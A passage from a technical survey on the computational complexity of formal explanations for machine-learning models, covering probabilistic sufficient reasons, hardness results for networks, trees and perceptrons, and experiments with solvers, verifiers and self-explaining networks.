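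We choose the values in x so that the extra coin is 1 and the network accepts x. Suppose a reason fixes one feature from each pair. No pair can then be (0, 0), and all pairs have exactly one 1 with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If p is the share of assignments that satisfy φ for this choice, the network accepts with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)/2 + 2⁻ᵏp, which is at least 1/2 exactly when p is. Any other reason with at most k features leaves some pair completely free. That pair is (0, 0) a quarter of the time, and the probability of acceptance is then at most 3/8 + 2⁻ᵏ/2, which is too low. (A tie counts as a yes here, which doesn't change the complexity of E-MAJSAT.)

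Adding coins can change the threshold. For example, if the network also accepts whenever another coin is 1, an acceptance probability of q becomes (1 + q)/2, and the threshold rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

### A gap between two thresholds

The count is hard only when the probability is extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore study a version with a gap γ, in which an algorithm must accept sets whose probability is at least δ and reject those whose probability is below δ − γ, but may do either in between. We can then check a set by drawing random completions. With δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.05, about 3,000 samples give the right answer with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features.

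This lowers the complexity from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most theorists expect BPP to equal P, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP.

Even with the gap, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a reason within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0. Reporting all n features already achieves a factor of n, so polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee only slightly better than that, if at all.

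A variant of the same construction proves this. Given a formula φ with m variables, we create two blocks of r features for each variable, plus N extra features, all 1 in x. A block is *on* if all its features are 1. The network accepts if all N extra features are 1, or if exactly one block of each pair is on and these blocks describe an assignment that satisfies φ.

If φ is satisfiable, we can fix the m blocks that describe a satisfying assignment. Each free block is on with probability 2⁻ʳ, so the network accepts with probability at least 1 − m/2ʳ. If φ is unsatisfiable, the network accepts only when all the extra features are 1, so leaving even a few of them free makes acceptance unlikely. With 100 variables, δ = 0.95, r = 11 and a million extra features, the smallest reason has at most 1,100 features if φ is satisfiable and a million if it isn't. Even a very poor approximation of the smallest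 reason's size would therefore solve SAT.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, extend the NP^PP-hardness and the n^(1−α) inapproximability result to ReLU networks with any discrete or continuous inputs. They also consider reasons for which the free features take their values from one fixed reference input instead of being drawn at random. Checking such a reason takes a single run of the network, so finding a smallest one is only NP-complete, but the smallest size is just as hard to approximate.

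### Decision trees: counting is easy, choosing is not

For a decision tree and uniformly random inputs, we can compute the probability for any S in linear time, so this step doesn't need a PP oracle. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason still has no polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed δ, unless P = NP.

Finding an irreducible probabilistic reason is also hard if δ is part of the input, although the deletion algorithm easily finds an irreducible strict reason. The proof starts from a formula with two literals per clause and a partial assignment to its variables. The problem is to decide whether we can unset some of the assigned variables without lowering the expected number of true clauses, when unset variables take random values. This problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from the clique problem.

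We turn the question into one about trees by building a tree that first reads a few free features, which select a clause at random, and then tests that clause's variables. The probability that the tree accepts is then the expected fraction of true clauses. A further construction shows that an algorithm for finding irreducible reasons could answer the question. The paper leaves open whether irreducible reasons are also hard to find when δ is fixed in advance.

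Kozachinskiy shows that smallest δ-sufficient reasons are as hard to approximate for trees as for circuits. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, this result assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time has an exponent that grows only like a power of log n), which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Allowing a gap between thresholds doesn't make the problem easier for trees, since we can already compute the probabilities exactly.

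Some restrictions on the tree do help. Suppose it tests every feature at only one node, and we want to explain an acceptance. Let best(u, s) be the highest probability of acceptance from node u on if we fix at most s of the features tested there or below. It is the larger of two values:

- If we fix the feature at u, it is best(c, s − 1), where c is the child that x's value leads to.
- If we leave it free, it is the average of best(left, s₁) and best(right, s₂), for the best way of dividing s into s₁ + s₂.

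For the lender's tree and the input (1, 1, 1), the value at the root is 3/8 for s = 0, 3/4 for s = 1 and 1 for s = 2. A smallest 3/4-sufficient reason therefore has one feature, and a smallest strict reason has two.

The same method works if, for a fixed c, each subtree shares at most c features with the rest of the tree. The algorithm then also has to record which of these shared features it has fixed, which gives at most 2ᶜ cases per node.

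Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, prove that finding smallest probabilistic reasons is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the number of accepting or rejecting leaves, whichever is smaller. When inputs are uniformly random, having few rejecting leaves, say ℓ, might help because it limits how many kinds of feature there are. On the path to each of these leaves, a feature may be absent, need the value it has in x, or need the opposite value. Features with the same role on all ℓ paths are interchangeable, so there are at most 3^ℓ kinds, and we only have to decide how many features of each kind to fix.

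The problem is also easier for monotone models, in which changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Fixing a feature of an accepted input at 1 then never lowers the probability of acceptance, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. This makes repeated deletion reliable, so we can find an irreducible δ-sufficient reason for monotone trees and FBDDs in polynomial time under the uniform distribution. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that repeated deletion is also reliable for perceptrons under any product distribution, although each check may be hard.

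### Perceptrons: choosing is easy, counting is not

Perceptrons have the opposite difficulty. If all inputs are equally likely, fixing the k most important features makes the prediction at least as likely to stay the same as fixing any other k features. Subercaseaux and colleagues illustrate this with the weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The most important features are 1, 3 and 4. The probability that the prediction stays the same is 1/4 with nothing fixed, and fixing these features in order raises it to 1/2, 7/8 and 1.

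We therefore only have to find the first k at which the probability reaches δ. But with large weights, deciding whether a probability close to δ is above or below it requires an exact count. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that we can't compute the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. With small whole-number weights, the knapsack table gives the exact probabilities, so we can compute the size in polynomial time.

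For large weights, the algorithm relaxes the threshold and may return a smallest δ*-sufficient reason for any δ* within ε of δ. It picks δ* at random from this range and uses binary search to find the right k, estimating each probability by sampling. Because δ* is random, it is unlikely to be so close to one of the true probabilities that a sampling error puts the estimate on the wrong side of δ*. The running time is roughly proportional to n/(ε²γ²), where γ is the permitted chance of failure.

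Subercaseaux and colleagues describe the algorithm as already computationally demanding for 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, where their formula requires more than 100 million samples at each step of the search. Most of this computation is needed because the reason must be exactly the smallest for some threshold.

One of the proposed uses needs only a reason that has a probability of at least δ − ε and is no larger than the smallest δ-sufficient one. We can find such a reason by running the same search with the fixed threshold δ − ε/2 and estimating each probability to within ε/2. If the smallest δ-sufficient reason has K features, its estimated probability passes this threshold, so the search never needs more than K features. With the same numbers, about 1,500 samples at each of nine steps are enough.

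Such guarantees do not show how much larger the reason would be at a slightly different threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that a small increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest reason by almost √n.

The ranking by importance also depends on the uniform distribution. Suppose a perceptron with binary features a and b accepts when 3a + 2b ≥ 5, so both features must be 1. If a is 1 with probability 0.99 and b is 1 with probability 0.5, fixing a at 1 gives an acceptance probability of 0.5, while fixing b at 1 gives 0.99, although a has the larger weight. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for product distributions in general.

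### Linear explanations of any model

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) change the form of explanation instead of restricting the model. With features coded as −1 and +1, they explain the model's output f(x) with a list of weights w that has at most k nonzero entries and satisfies w·x = f(x). In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that her low debt subtracts 3 percentage points and her short credit history adds 11.

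The ideal explanation would minimize the *relevance error*, which is the average squared difference between f(z) and f(x) over random inputs z with w·z = w·x. Koriche and colleagues show that minimizing it is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. They instead minimize the *fidelity error*, which is the average squared difference between w·z and f(z) over all random inputs z. This error is easy to estimate by sampling.

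If an input's probability falls by a factor of e^σ for every feature that differs from x, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error, where k is the number of features in the explanation. An input z drawn from this distribution matches x on those k features with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ, so w·z = w·x with at least that probability. Whenever this equality holds, w·z equals f(x), and the two errors coincide.

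When k = 5 and σ = 3, each feature changes with a probability of about 5% and the factor is about 1.3. Under the uniform distribution (σ = 0), the factor is 32. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for explanations that describe the model close to x. Minimizing the fidelity error on a sample is still NP-hard, so Koriche and colleagues offer an exact method for moderate sizes and a polynomial-time approximation.

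### Averaging over all inputs restores monotonicity

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues treat many of these problems as one. The task is always to find a small set S with v(S) ≥ δ, for one of four value functions:

| Kind of reason | For one decision f(x) | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Probability that z gets the same decision as x, given that they agree on S | Average of this over random x |
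| Contrastive | Probability that z gets a different decision from x, given that they agree outside S | Average of this over random x |

A value function is *monotone* if adding a feature never lowers it. It is *supermodular* if the gain from adding a feature to the feature set S never shrinks as S grows, and *submodular* if that gain never grows. The value functions for one decision have none of these properties, even under the uniform distribution.

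The whole-model functions are monotone under every distribution. For sufficient reasons, we can show this by dividing all inputs into groups that agree on the features in S. If the model approves a share p of a group, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature to S splits each group into smaller ones, and because this expression is convex in p, its average over the smaller groups can't be lower than its value for the original group.

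For the lender's rule and uniformly random applicants, revealing income raises the average from 17/32 to 13/16, but for the refused applicant (1, 0, 0), revealing income lowers the probability of refusal from 5/8 to 1/4. A whole-model reason can therefore have a high average and still be misleading about an individual decision.

If the features are independent, the function for sufficient reasons is also supermodular, and the one for contrastive reasons is submodular. For sufficient reasons, for example, the gain from revealing the guarantor is 1/32 if we know no other feature, 1/16 if we know either the income or the record, and 1/8 if we know both.

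The general proof codes the decisions as −1 and +1. Under a product distribution, we can write any model as a sum of uncorrelated terms, one for each set of features. If a term's weight is its mean square, the average for S is 1/2 plus half the total weight of the terms whose features all lie in S. Adding a feature to a larger S completes at least as many terms, so the gain from adding it never decreases as S grows. The contrastive function for S is 1 minus the sufficient function for all the other features, so its gain from adding a feature never increases as S grows.

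Without independence, both properties can fail. For example, if x₁ and x₂ always agree and the model outputs x₁, revealing x₂ adds 1/2 by itself but nothing once x₁ is known.

Monotonicity is enough for the deletion algorithm to work again. We can therefore find an irreducible whole-model δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. The same holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, under the empirical distribution of a list of inputs, because we can group the listed inputs by their values on S and count the decisions in each group.

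A model can have more than one irreducible reason here, whereas it has only one when reasons are strict and cover the whole model. For a majority vote among 21 features under the uniform distribution, all sets of 10 features have the same value, and smaller sets have lower values. If δ equals that value, each of the 352,716 sets of 10 features is an irreducible reason.

### Approximation guarantees for neural networks

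Bassan and colleagues approximate a *smallest* whole-model reason with the greedy algorithm, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain. They prove that, for neural networks and tree ensembles with independent features and an empirical distribution over N inputs, the resulting contrastive reason is within a factor proportional to ln N of the smallest. For sufficient reasons, the guarantee has an additional term that depends on the *curvature*, a measure of how much a feature's gain can grow.

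Together, the two assumptions are very restrictive. If m features vary independently, at least 2ᵐ inputs have positive probability, so a list of 10,000 inputs can have independent features only if at most 13 features vary. We could then find the exact answer by trying every set of those features, since there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192. In general, for a list of N inputs, there are at most N sets to try.

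Even monotonicity can fail if we try to avoid this by drawing the free features from the list independently of the fixed ones, because doing so creates hybrids. Suppose the list contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model accepts when the two features are equal. With nothing fixed, every drawn input gets the same decision as x. If we fix the first feature, half of the draws are hybrids that the model rejects.

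Koriche and Bounia (2026) object in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that such a distribution covers a negligible part of the input space, and that the greedy algorithm may therefore miss how features interact. They assume a product distribution that gives every input a positive probability.

Under such a distribution, the greedy algorithm can return a much larger set than necessary. Suppose a model outputs the parity of x₁ and x₂ for 7/8 of all inputs. Three switch features select the remaining inputs, for which the model outputs the majority vote of 101 other features. The set {1, 2} gives an average agreement of 88% under the uniform distribution. But adding x₁ or x₂ doesn't raise the agreement unless the other is already in the set, so with δ = 0.88 the greedy algorithm first adds all 104 other features and ends with 106 instead of 2.

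This doesn't contradict the guarantee if the curvature compares a feature's first gain with its last, because x₁ has a first gain of zero, which makes the guarantee infinite. However, *Unifying Formal Explanations* prints the inverse of that ratio, which would make the guarantee a small constant.

Koriche and Bounia search directly for the terms with the most weight. Their algorithm goes through the features in order, estimates the total weight of the terms that agree on the features considered so far, and abandons a branch when its weight is too small. In the example, it would find the parity term, which has over three quarters of the weight. It then looks for the k features that contain the most weight, and with high probability returns a set whose average is within ε of the best possible.

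The algorithm's running time is polynomial in n and (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. The algorithm is therefore practical only for small k. The model can be a black box. In experiments on neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than a greedy algorithm did, especially for larger k.

### Results by distribution

| Model | Task | Distribution | Result |
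|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | Smallest reason, fixed δ < 1 | Uniform | NP^PP-complete; a factor of n^(1−α) is NP-hard |
| MLPs | The same, with a gap | Uniform | In NP^BPP; equally hard to approximate |
| Decision trees | Smallest reason | Uniform | NP-complete |
| Decision trees | Irreducible reason, δ in the input | Uniform | Not in P unless P = NP |
| Monotone trees and FBDDs | Irreducible reason | Uniform | P |
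| Perceptrons, large weights | Smallest reason | Uniform | Intractable exactly; randomized polynomial time if δ may vary by ε |
| Perceptrons | Smallest reason, if δ may vary by ε | Independent features | Open |
| Decision trees | Irreducible whole-model reason | Independent features | P |
| Any polynomial-time model | Irreducible whole-model reason | List of N inputs | P |
| Any polynomial-time model | Best whole-model set of k features, within ε | Independent features, every input possible | Randomized; fixed-parameter tractable in k, c and 1/ε |

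## Worst-case hardness, practical solvers and the meaning of interpretability

Barceló and colleagues rank classes of models by how hard it is to answer explanation queries about them. Treating this as a ranking of interpretability requires three premises:

1. A model is interpretable if people can get explanations of its decisions.
2. Explaining a decision means answering queries such as the smallest change, the smallest sufficient reason and the completion count.
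3. A query counts as answerable only if one algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for every model in the class.

All three are open to objections, some of which Barceló and colleagues raise themselves.

### A tractable model can be unreadable

The decision tree for the parity of 20 features has over a million leaves, too many for anyone to read, but explanation queries about its decisions are easy to answer. For every input, changing any one feature reverses the decision, the only sufficient reason contains all 20 features, and the tree accepts exactly half of the completions whenever at least one feature is free. A person could receive these answers for hundreds of inputs without realising that the tree only checks whether the number of 1s is odd. This rule is the best explanation of the model, but none of the queries returns it.

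The tree has no real computational advantage either, although trees as a class have better complexity results than neural networks. Tractability is relative to the size of the model, and this tree is as large as a table of all 2²⁰ inputs. A neural network with 20 hidden units can compute the same function, and evaluating it on every input takes about a million runs, so replacing it with the tree would save very little work.

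The definition seems to be meant only for comparing classes of models, so a claim about a particular tree's interpretability also needs a limit on the tree's size.

Understanding a model also involves more than explaining single decisions. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they study only single decisions, and say that their framework extends easily to questions about the whole model. But the ranking of models by ease of explanation can then reverse. Smallest sufficient reasons are easier to find for perceptrons than for decision trees when explaining a single decision, but harder when explaining the whole model.

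### A correct reason can be useless

The second premise fails if people can't use the answers. *EXP-CAM* (2025) examines strict sufficient reasons for a small three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. These reasons typically include large contiguous regions of the digit, so they do little to show what the network responded to. The paper's method keeps only 1–2% of the pixels while preserving the label and the network's confidence. But it finds these pixels by optimisation and doesn't prove that the label would stay the same however the other pixels were filled in.

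Even a short explanation can be hard to understand. The refused loan applicant can follow a reason with two facts because she knows what a guarantor is, but the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to most people. Researchers need experiments, not complexity theory, to find out whether people understand an answer.

Barceló and colleagues accept much of this, since they don't present their definition as the right one. They also point out that their comparisons depend on which queries one picks, and they call finding a definition without this dependence a challenge for future work.

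These objections do not refute the weaker claim that hardness can count against a class of models, even if tractability counts little in its favour. People cannot understand an answer that cannot be computed. But this claim still needs the third premise.

### Trained models need not be worst cases

The hardness proofs use networks built from logical formulas and graphs. A network that a lender trained on past loans may contain nothing similar, and the proofs don't establish how long it takes to explain that network. Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case focus as a limitation and suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a class of models is to interpret in practice. The size of a perceptron's weights and the number of trees in an ensemble are two such parameters.

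Worst cases matter to people who can't choose the model. Suppose a regulator requires every lender to give refused applicants the shortest sufficient reason. The regulator can't assume that this reason will be easy to compute for every lender's network, and a lender that wanted to avoid the requirement could deliberately build a network for which it is hard.

A lender that wants to explain its own network, however, only needs an algorithm that works on that network, and finding out whether one exists takes experiments.

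### Solvers on small models

A solver is a general-purpose program for problems such as SAT. It can take exponential time in the worst case but is often fast. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) is an early test on small neural networks. It uses a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. (A variable that is 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU unit is off or on.)

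The solver generally found an irreducible sufficient reason in a fraction of a second. Smallest reasons took much longer to find, as expected from the theory.

Yu and colleagues ran a larger test on 24 public datasets, which they turned into 62 by dividing the numeric features into four, five or six intervals. They trained three kinds of model on each:

- rule lists, which apply the first if-then rule that fits the input
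- boosted trees, with 25 trees of depth 3 for each class
- binarized neural networks, the largest with hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 units

For each test input, they listed 20 of the smallest sufficient reasons and 20 of the smallest contrastive ones. Without any restriction on the inputs, finding one of these sufficient reasons took an average of 2 milliseconds for rule lists, 80 for boosted trees and 196 for the networks, even though the problem for networks is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

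Popular heuristic methods don't try to solve this problem exactly, but most were slower. For the networks, Anchor took 11 seconds per explanation, LIME took 16 seconds and SHAP took about three minutes, though SHAP took only 6 milliseconds for boosted trees. The heuristic explanations also often weren't sufficient reasons. For the networks, the features that SHAP weighted in favour of the decision were sufficient 59% of the time on average. The figures were 8% for LIME and 7% for Anchor.

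These models are tiny by current standards, and their average accuracy on test data was only 76% to 80%. The experiments show that worst-case hardness doesn't rule out fast exact explanations for small trained models, but they don't show how far this extends.

### In-distribution rules in practice

Yu and colleagues also recomputed the explanations using if-then rules extracted from data as background knowledge. They found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average. Extracting them took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets and up to 50 minutes for the other three. They used only rules with at most five conditions, counting the conclusion, to compute the explanations.

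The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient reason, without and with the rules, for four datasets about income, reoffending and lending.

| Dataset | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

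Contrastive reasons necessarily grew. For the networks on Adult, for example, the smallest one grew from 1.40 features to 2.15. Some individual reasons changed far more. Across all the datasets, one sufficient reason shrank from 17 features to 2, and one contrastive reason grew from 1 feature to 15.

The rules act as a detector, so the running times are some evidence of whether restricting the inputs slows explanation in practice. These are the average times per explanation in milliseconds, again without and with the rules.

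| Query | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 2 → 1 | 80 → 82 | 196 → 152 |
| Contrastive reason | 1 → 2 | 97 → 151 | 179 → 199 |

Yu and colleagues write that the rules make computing sufficient reasons significantly faster for all three kinds of model, but on average it got no faster for boosted trees. Computing contrastive reasons became slower for all three, by more than half for boosted trees.

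This pattern makes sense because the solver confirms that a set of features is sufficient by proving that no counterexample exists, and each rule excludes some possible counterexamples. To find a contrastive reason, the solver has to produce an input that satisfies all the rules, which usually means changing more features.

The way the rules are written also affects how long explanations take to compute. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules from Eclat, a standard rule-mining algorithm that can't express conditions such as "not married", so it needs several rules where one would do. With the extra rules, contrastive reasons took longer to compute for rule lists, and both kinds of reason took longer for boosted trees.

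None of these average slowdowns is close to exponential. But the experiment doesn't test the strongest theoretical claim, that a detector can make an easy classifier hard to explain. Even without a detector, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for rule lists, large tree ensembles and neural networks. A direct test would need single decision trees or perceptrons, for which the check is in P until we add a detector.

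The shorter reasons are also only as reliable as the rules. On held-out data, the average rule failed for just under 1% of inputs. Together, the 2,000 rules could exclude from about 1% of new inputs to nearly all of them, depending on how much the rules' exceptions overlap. Some of the shortening may therefore come from excluding inputs that do occur.

The rules also changed the heuristic methods' scores. For the networks, the share of sufficient SHAP explanations rose from 59% to 95% because the rules excluded many of the counterexamples. This comparison also depends on the rules being true.

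### Verifiers on larger networks

For larger neural networks, researchers use verifiers instead of general-purpose solvers. A typical verifier first computes rough bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it picks a ReLU unit, considers separately the cases where the unit is on and off, and repeats. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units, so users set a time limit. The resulting explanations are usually also local, covering only small changes to the free features.

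De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speed up the deletion algorithm by testing features in batches where possible, reusing the case distinctions from earlier checks, and looking for counterexamples close to the best candidate from the previous search. Their method was up to 13 times faster than the methods they compared it with on networks with 20 ReLU units, and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100.

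They also tested much larger image classifiers, one with three layers and about 25,000 ReLU units and one with seven layers and about 230,000. The ordinary method works poorly on these networks. When a check is inconclusive, the method has to keep the feature because it can't prove that dropping it is safe. The verifier found no counterexamples in these experiments, so every feature in the resulting reasons was kept because a check was inconclusive. The reasons are still sufficient, but there is no evidence that any of their features is necessary. For the seven-layer network on MNIST, the reasons contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average.

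De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose labeling such features "unknown" and letting them vary in all later checks. This enlarges the space searched for counterexamples.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary: features kept | Time per image | With unknowns: features kept (with a counterexample) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, MNIST | 248 | 45 minutes | 255 (160) | 10 minutes |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 2.5 hours | 462 (210) | 19 minutes |
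| 7 layers, MNIST | 452 | 4.0 hours | 457 (207) | 74 minutes |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 7.1 hours | 733 (467) | 1.8 hours |

The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Both networks were also trained to be robust to small changes in their input, so they are not typical.

The new labels are weaker than they appear, because the counterexample for a feature may depend on also changing the unknown features, which the final reason holds fixed. In the paper's introductory example, a small network with nine inputs, the new method returns features 6, 7, 8 and 9 and labels feature 8 as having a counterexample. The ordinary method had already proved that features 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient without it.

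### Networks with restricted structure

A developer can also choose a network that is easier to explain. For neural additive models, where a separate small network processes each feature, Bassan and colleagues found provably smallest local reasons in an average of 36 seconds for breast-cancer data and 133 seconds for credit data. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, their algorithm took 318 seconds, while the deletion algorithm took 146 or 250 seconds, depending on the order of the features. But their algorithm's reasons contained 5.6 features on average, compared with 15.6 and 9.5 for the deletion algorithm.

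They also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced sample points per check. This took only 5 to 7 seconds, but a verifier confirmed just 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on HELOC.

Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a guarantor who matters only if the applicant has a bad record. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow components that read several features. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks, even if each component reads at most some constant number of features.

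The check is hard even when each component reads only two features. Given a formula whose clauses have two literals each, we create a component for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The model accepts if more than t clauses are false. For an accepted input, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no assignment leaves t or fewer clauses false. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is MAX-2-SAT, which is NP-complete.

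Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways to avoid the hardness. One is to group components that share features, directly or through a chain of other components. The groups then share no features with each other, so the worst case for the model is the sum of the worst cases for the groups. If every group has at most a fixed number of features, the number of solver calls needed to find a smallest reason grows linearly with the size of the model.

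The other is to strengthen the definition of a sufficient reason, so that the free features can take different values in each component. The applicant might have a guarantor in one component but not in another. A reason that holds even under these impossible combinations also meets the original definition, but it may be longer than necessary.

On nine tabular datasets, the grouping method found smaller reasons on average than two versions of the deletion algorithm. On HELOC, its reasons contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for deletion, and finding them took 12 minutes instead of about 50. Refaeli and colleagues say that the method was slower only on California Housing, but by their figures it was also slightly slower than one version of deletion on Diabetes. The stronger definition gave the smallest reasons on average on only four of the nine datasets, although it was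 usually much faster than deletion.

Bicycle-rental data showed the limits of grouping. As the components grew from two features to four, and the largest permitted group from four to six, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. The method solved every case with components of two or three features, but finishing was much harder with four.

### Networks that output their own reasons

One can train a network to supply a reason itself instead of searching for one after training. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur give a network a second output that scores each feature from 0 to 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason.

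During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, the features in the proposed reason keep their values and the others get new ones. The training objective rewards correct predictions, the same decision on both passes, and short reasons. The new values can come from a fixed reference input, random draws, or an adversarial attack, which searches nearby inputs for one that reverses the decision. Each of these sources corresponds to a different kind of sufficiency.

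With adversarial attacks, the results on images were as follows. "Faithful" is the share of test images whose proposed reason passed the sufficiency test.

| Dataset | Size of reason (% of input) | Faithful | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

The network produces the reason together with its prediction, in under a millisecond. On ImageNet, Anchors took two minutes per image. Its reasons were faithful more often than the network's (89%) but contained 20% of the input. These comparisons are between different networks, because the search methods were applied to ordinary networks not trained to provide reasons.

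On two language tasks, the reasons were faithful for 95% to 98% of the texts but contained 29% to 54% of the words. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more with adversarial attacks. The developer also has to tune how strongly the objective rewards short reasons. On MNIST, with a fixed reference input and almost no reward for short reasons, the network selected about half of the pixels.

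This method is faster, but it lacks the proof that comes with a strict reason. The reader of a single explanation knows only that most explanations passed a test on other inputs. On ImageNet, about one in five failed. The true failure rate for nearby inputs may be higher, because an attack can miss a counterexample. The reason is also not guaranteed to be irreducible.

One more run of the network is enough to check whether a reason that uses a fixed reference input is sufficient. For an adversarial reason, a verifier could check the proposed reason with a single query instead of one per feature. That might be practical for small networks, but verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art ones, according to Bassan and colleagues' work on additive models.
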